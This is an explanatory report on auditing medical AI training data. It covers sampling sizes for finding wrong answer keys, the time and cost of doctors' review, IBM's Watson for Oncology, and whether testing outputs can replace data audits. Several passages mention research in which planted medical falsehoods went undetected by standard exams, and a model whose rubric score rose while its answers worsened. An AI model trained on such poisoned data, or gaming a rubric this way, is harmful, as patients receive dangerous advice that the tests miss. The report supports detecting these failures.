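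Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had their doctors review three question-and-answer pairs for each instruction template. Three correct pairs would rule out only an error rate above 63%. The team acknowledges that this review could limit systematic errors but not errors in individual items. The review was a good way to improve the instructions, but it covered too few answers to give a good estimate of how many were wrong.

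A low overall error rate can also hide a cluster of dangerous errors. If 100 of 10,000 answer keys concern drug doses in kidney disease, and half of those 100 are wrong but all the other keys are right, the overall error rate is only 0.5%. A random sample of 300 from the full set would include about three of the kidney questions, and there is a 22% chance that it would contain no wrong keys. The auditor could instead take a separate sample of 30 from the 100 kidney questions. Even if only ten of the 100 were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 2%. Kidney dosing, insulin, pregnancy and medicines for children are obvious candidates for separate samples.

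Reading samples of pretraining text is an impractical way for doctors to find rare false documents. If 1 in 100,000 documents were false, which is about the lowest dose of planted misinformation that Alber and colleagues tested, doctors would have to read about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one. At five minutes each, one doctor would need 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work, and the other false documents would remain in the corpus. Goh and colleagues also call it impractical for experts to screen whole corpora. Developers instead have to choose which text to admit and use software to remove known errors.

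### How to use doctors' time

Ye and colleagues designed their audit so that each step would justify the effort of the next. Software first looked for suspicious keys. One doctor then read seven of the flagged keys and agreed that all seven had a real problem. This result was encouraging, but it would occur about 6% of the time even if a third of the flags were wrong. The team recomputed the answers and sent the largest disagreements to doctors only after this check.

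Doctors can save considerable time by checking only the questions whose answers are in doubt. Of the 1,047 test questions, 286 had a recomputed answer that conflicted with the original key, and the copies of Gemini produced no agreed answer for another 160. At 5.4 minutes a question, the average in another project, doctors would need about 40 hours to check those 446 questions, compared with 94 hours for the whole test set. Questions with long patient histories would take longer, but the proportion of time saved would be similar.

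The check is weakest on the 601 questions where the software agreed with the key. If all five copies of Gemini make the same mistake as the key, no doctor looks at the question. This is a real danger with outdated rules, which Gemini and whoever wrote the key may have learned from the same web pages.

Using a model from another developer would help somewhat, though it was probably trained on many of those pages too. Making the software quote the current guideline for each answer would help more. Doctors should also check some of the questions that everyone agrees on. Checking a random 100 of those 601 questions would take another nine hours and, if all 100 were correct, would put the error rate among the 601 below about 3%. The whole job would then take 49 hours, about half as long as checking everything.

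### What the checking costs

Lyu and colleagues are unusually open about what it cost to have doctors correct AI-written rubrics. The 111 doctors spent 632.2 hours on 7,034 questions at $24 an hour, or $15,172.80 in total. That comes to about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 a question.

A hospital in a richer country would pay much more. The last column below assumes an illustrative specialist rate of $150 an hour.

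| Task | Doctors' time | Cost at $24 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question at the average pace | 5.4 minutes | $2.16 | $13.48 |
| All 7,034 questions | 632 hours | $15,173 | $94,830 |
| 300 dosing keys, with two doctors spending 15 minutes each | 150 hours | $3,600 | $22,500 |
| Aloe's 1.6 million medical examples at the average pace | 144,000 hours | $3.5 million | $21.6 million |

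A start-up or a large hospital could carefully check 300 dosing keys. Checking all the training examples for Aloe, one modest family of models, would occupy about 70 doctors for a year.

The average pace may also be too fast for difficult questions. Each rubric went through an average of 1.34 rounds with two doctors in each, so 5.4 minutes allows about two minutes per review. If that total also includes the three doctors who first compared the answers to each question, each doctor had about one minute. In that time, a doctor can reject plainly bad advice but would struggle to look up a kidney guideline.

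The doctors who worked for Ding and colleagues had a heavier load. At least two clinicians approved each of the 311,088 retained items. That is more than 622,000 approvals in two months, or about 90 per doctor every working day. A doctor who did nothing else would have had five minutes for each one. Because an approval given after thirty seconds is weak evidence, an audit should record how long reviewers spent on each item.

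### Watson for Oncology

A system can give bad advice even when doctors supply its training data. The best-known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It is older than today's chatbots and worked differently, but its recommendations also depended on supervision, which came from doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that an IBM Watson Health executive presented in 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The training used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and IBM had set these numbers "without statistical input". Some of Watson's advice departed from national guidelines. In one case, it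 recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

The hospital said it believed this recommendation came from a test of the system and did not concern a real patient. The slides do not mention anyone coming to harm.

Critics focused mostly on the invented patients, but the hospital had a reasonable defence. It had started with real cases and said that old records do not always reflect the newest standards of care. Invented cases can be good training data if they cover the right range of patients and someone checks the answers. With so few cases and so few doctors, Watson learned the preferences of a small group.

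Those doctors knew they were doing this. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an earlier STAT investigation, describes three of them deciding what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The evidence was thin, and one said, "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision." They still had to choose, and hospitals abroad received their choice as Watson's advice. Another trainer called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that its long experience was the next best thing to a trial.

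How often IBM's Watson agreed with doctors depended heavily on where they worked. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies and found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, advanced disease and places with limited access to the recommended drugs. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* reports 96.4% agreement on lung cancer at an Indian hospital but 49% on gastric cancer in South Korea, where the guidelines differed from the New York hospital's practice. Low agreement does not prove that Watson was wrong, since the local doctors could have been. But because agreement varies so much by location, a record of a doctor's approval is incomplete without the doctor's hospital and the guideline used.

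Watson would have passed an audit that checked only whether doctors had verified the training cases. The record proposed above would have raised questions, because it requires a second reviewer from another hospital and a named guideline.

More reviewers help only if their mistakes differ. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors because they learned the same local habit, the majority is no more accurate than one of them. Good doctors also disagree, as they did on nearly half of the answer pairs that Lyu and colleagues showed them. Where reviewers still differ after discussion, the record should list every acceptable answer, and the developer should not reward the model for only one of them.

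### Can testing the answers replace checking the data?

Many people would test only the model's outputs and not audit its training data. Regulators license doctors largely on how they perform, without reviewing every book they have read. Patients receive the finished model, and its training data is vast and mostly secret. The FDA's discussion paper also tends to favor testing outputs.

Some evidence supports this view. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained their largest model without the examples based on clinical guidelines, which had some of the clearest sources in the dataset. Its average on five medical tests rose from 53.8% to 54.3%, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the original model's about as often as before. Well-documented data does not automatically make a better model. The tests may also have failed to measure what a model learns from the guidelines. The team found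 that its AI judge was worse than clinicians at telling answers apart on harmlessness, where guidelines should matter most.

Critics of relying on testing alone can cite three findings from earlier experiments. Models trained on planted medical falsehoods scored as well on standard exams as models trained without them. Another model's rubric score rose while its answers got worse. Many of the answer keys in MedCalc-Bench were wrong.

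The first two findings reveal problems with particular tests more than with testing itself. Clinicians who read the poisoned models' output did find more harmful passages, and a different set of doctor-written criteria revealed the worse answers. Goh and colleagues recommend testing with complex cases because they expect these to show faulty reasoning more clearly than exam questions do. But the researchers who planted the falsehoods knew which topics to examine. Without that knowledge, a hospital testing a commercial model could ask thousands of sensible questions and never ask about the one drug the model gets wrong.

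The third finding is harder to answer because a test is only as good as its answer keys, so anyone who relies on testing still has to audit some data. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch study of Watson, shows how much a test's result depends on the reference. The researchers compared Watson's advice on invented patients with both Dutch and American guidelines. The American comparison raised none of the study's orange or red flags, so they concluded that differences between the guidelines explained at least part of Watson's disagreement with the Dutch one. Output testing worked well here because the researchers knew which guideline each answer should match.

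Rare errors are as hard to find in answers as in data. If doctors read 300 random answers and find no harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers could still be close to 1%. If 1 answer in 100,000 were dangerous, testers would need to read about 300,000 answers to be fairly sure of seeing a single example. At that rate, if each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week asked one question, 3,000 of them would get dangerous advice.

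The comparison with doctors also gives some support for checking the data. Besides passing exams, doctors attend accredited schools and then work for years under supervision, so others have checked how they learned as well as what they can do. A model that learned an outdated rule would also repeat it to everyone who asks, while a doctor who learned it would affect only their own patients.

Secrecy makes an audit harder, but a developer could let an independent auditor inspect its answer keys under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can also learn a little without the developer's permission. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents tests of whether a model has trained on a known collection, with a limit on the rate of false alarms. One of its case studies uses medical questions and answers from the website HealthCareMagic. Such a test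 can show that a model probably learned from a collection, but someone would still have to check whether the answers in it were right.

The pretraining corpus is too large to read in full, but that doesn't justify leaving a few thousand answer keys unchecked. Checking a sample of 300 costs less than many hospitals spend on a single piece of equipment.

A hospital should still decide whether to use a model by testing it, because clean data cannot guarantee safe advice. A data audit is most useful for deciding what to test and what to repair. If auditors find that half of the answer keys on kidney dosing were wrong, testers can ask dozens of questions about kidney dosing. If a tester finds that the model wrongly advises a woman with an eGFR of 38 to stop metformin, the developer can look up the keys behind that advice, correct them and repeat the last stage of training. Without records of the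 training data, the developer can add an instruction about metformin and hope that the same mistake does not affect other drugs.
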